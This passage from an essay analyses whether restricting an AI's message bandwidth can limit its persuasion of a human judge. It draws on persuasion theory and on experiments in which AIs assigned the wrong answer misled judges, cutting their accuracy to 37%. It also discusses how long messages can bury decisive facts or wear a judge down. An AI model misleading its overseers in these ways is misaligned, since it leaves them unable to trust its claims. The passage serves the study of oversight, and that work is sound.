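Aybas and Turkel also prove a general limit on how much one more message can help the sender. If the sender's worst possible outcome counts as zero, going from k messages to k + 1 increases its expected gain by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message could therefore triple the expected gain, while a 102nd could add at most 2%. For this kind of persuasion, an extra message matters most when there are very few, far below Christiano's 100 million.

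A sender has another opportunity when the judge gives many verdicts. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm that wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With one two-valued message for each project, the firm can get 4/7 of them (about 57%) approved.

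Now suppose the firm has only one such message for every two projects. If it describes half of them and says nothing about the rest, it gets 29% approved. It can do better by sending one message about each pair. It recommends the pair whenever both projects are good, and one time in six when only one is. The probability of a recommendation is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

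and investors who receive one are exactly 7/8 sure of each project, so they approve both. By linking ever larger groups of projects, the firm can get close to 52%. Halving the number of messages has cost it only about five percentage points.

Le Treust and Tomala's general result gives the ceiling for any limit. Let c be the number of bits per project, λ the share of projects approved, and p the investors' belief that a rejected project is good. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When the limit restricts the firm, λ and p satisfy

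$$\tfrac{7}{8}\lambda + (1-\lambda)p = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \lambda H\!\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right) + (1-\lambda)H(p) = 1 - c$$

Solving these for several limits gives the following ceilings:

| Bits per project | Highest share approved |
|---|---|
| 0.69 or more | 57% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 18% |

Tight limits reduce persuasion, but the investors approve fewer bad projects only because they approve fewer projects overall. In every row, one in eight approved projects is bad, and the investors' average gain is zero, the same as if they rejected every project.

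The best reason for a narrow channel, which these models leave out, is that real judges don't reason perfectly. A long message can bury the decisive fact among many harmless ones, or wear down a judge who would have spotted a single weak argument. A short message has much less room to do either.

Narrow channels should also help more when the judge chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry only 20 bits but can distinguish about a million cases. The prosecutor's advantage came from choosing what to investigate, and an AI that could only answer the judge's questions would lose most of that advantage, provided someone could check its answers. The judge would still need to know which questions to ask.

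### What slowing down an AI achieved

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing restricted bandwidth on people when they limited an AI to the speed and message length of elite debaters. The limit reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, from about 14 to just under 10.

This is weak evidence about whether Christiano's limits would work, because the restricted AI still averaged 55 words per message. Estimates for ordinary English exceed two bits of new information per word, so a message of that length probably carries more than 100 bits. Participants also read about six messages each and remembered them. The length limit applied only to the average, because the models didn't reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers adjusted the instructions each day to bring the average close to the debaters'.

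Within that range, the AI wrote over 80% fewer words but lost only about 30% of its persuasive effect, so each remaining word was on average about four times as persuasive. Perhaps the AI kept its best arguments and dropped the padding. If so, a developer who wants persuasion to fall close to zero may have to cut messages far below 50 words, where nobody has measured the effect.

The limit also seems to have removed useful material. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so the ratings can't show how much accurate information they lost.

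A slower AI might also give people more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed without much scrutiny usually fade faster. But the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders, who wrote shorter messages and took longer to write them.

For a judge, reducing persuasion is worthwhile only if it improves verdicts. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges who began about 61% accurate ended up right 84% or 37% of the time, depending on whether the AI defended the truth. Suppose a limit on messages halved the AI's influence in both directions, so that these figures became about 73% and 49%. With an AI that defended the truth nine times out of ten, judges would be right

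$$0.9 \times 73\% + 0.1 \times 49\% \approx 71\%$$

of the time, compared with 79% without the limit. The limit would help only if the AI defended the truth less than about half the time, or if short messages weakened bad arguments more than good ones. Researchers could test the second possibility by repeating the experiment with factual questions, assigning the AI the wrong answer half the time, and varying the limit from 50 words down to a single yes or no.
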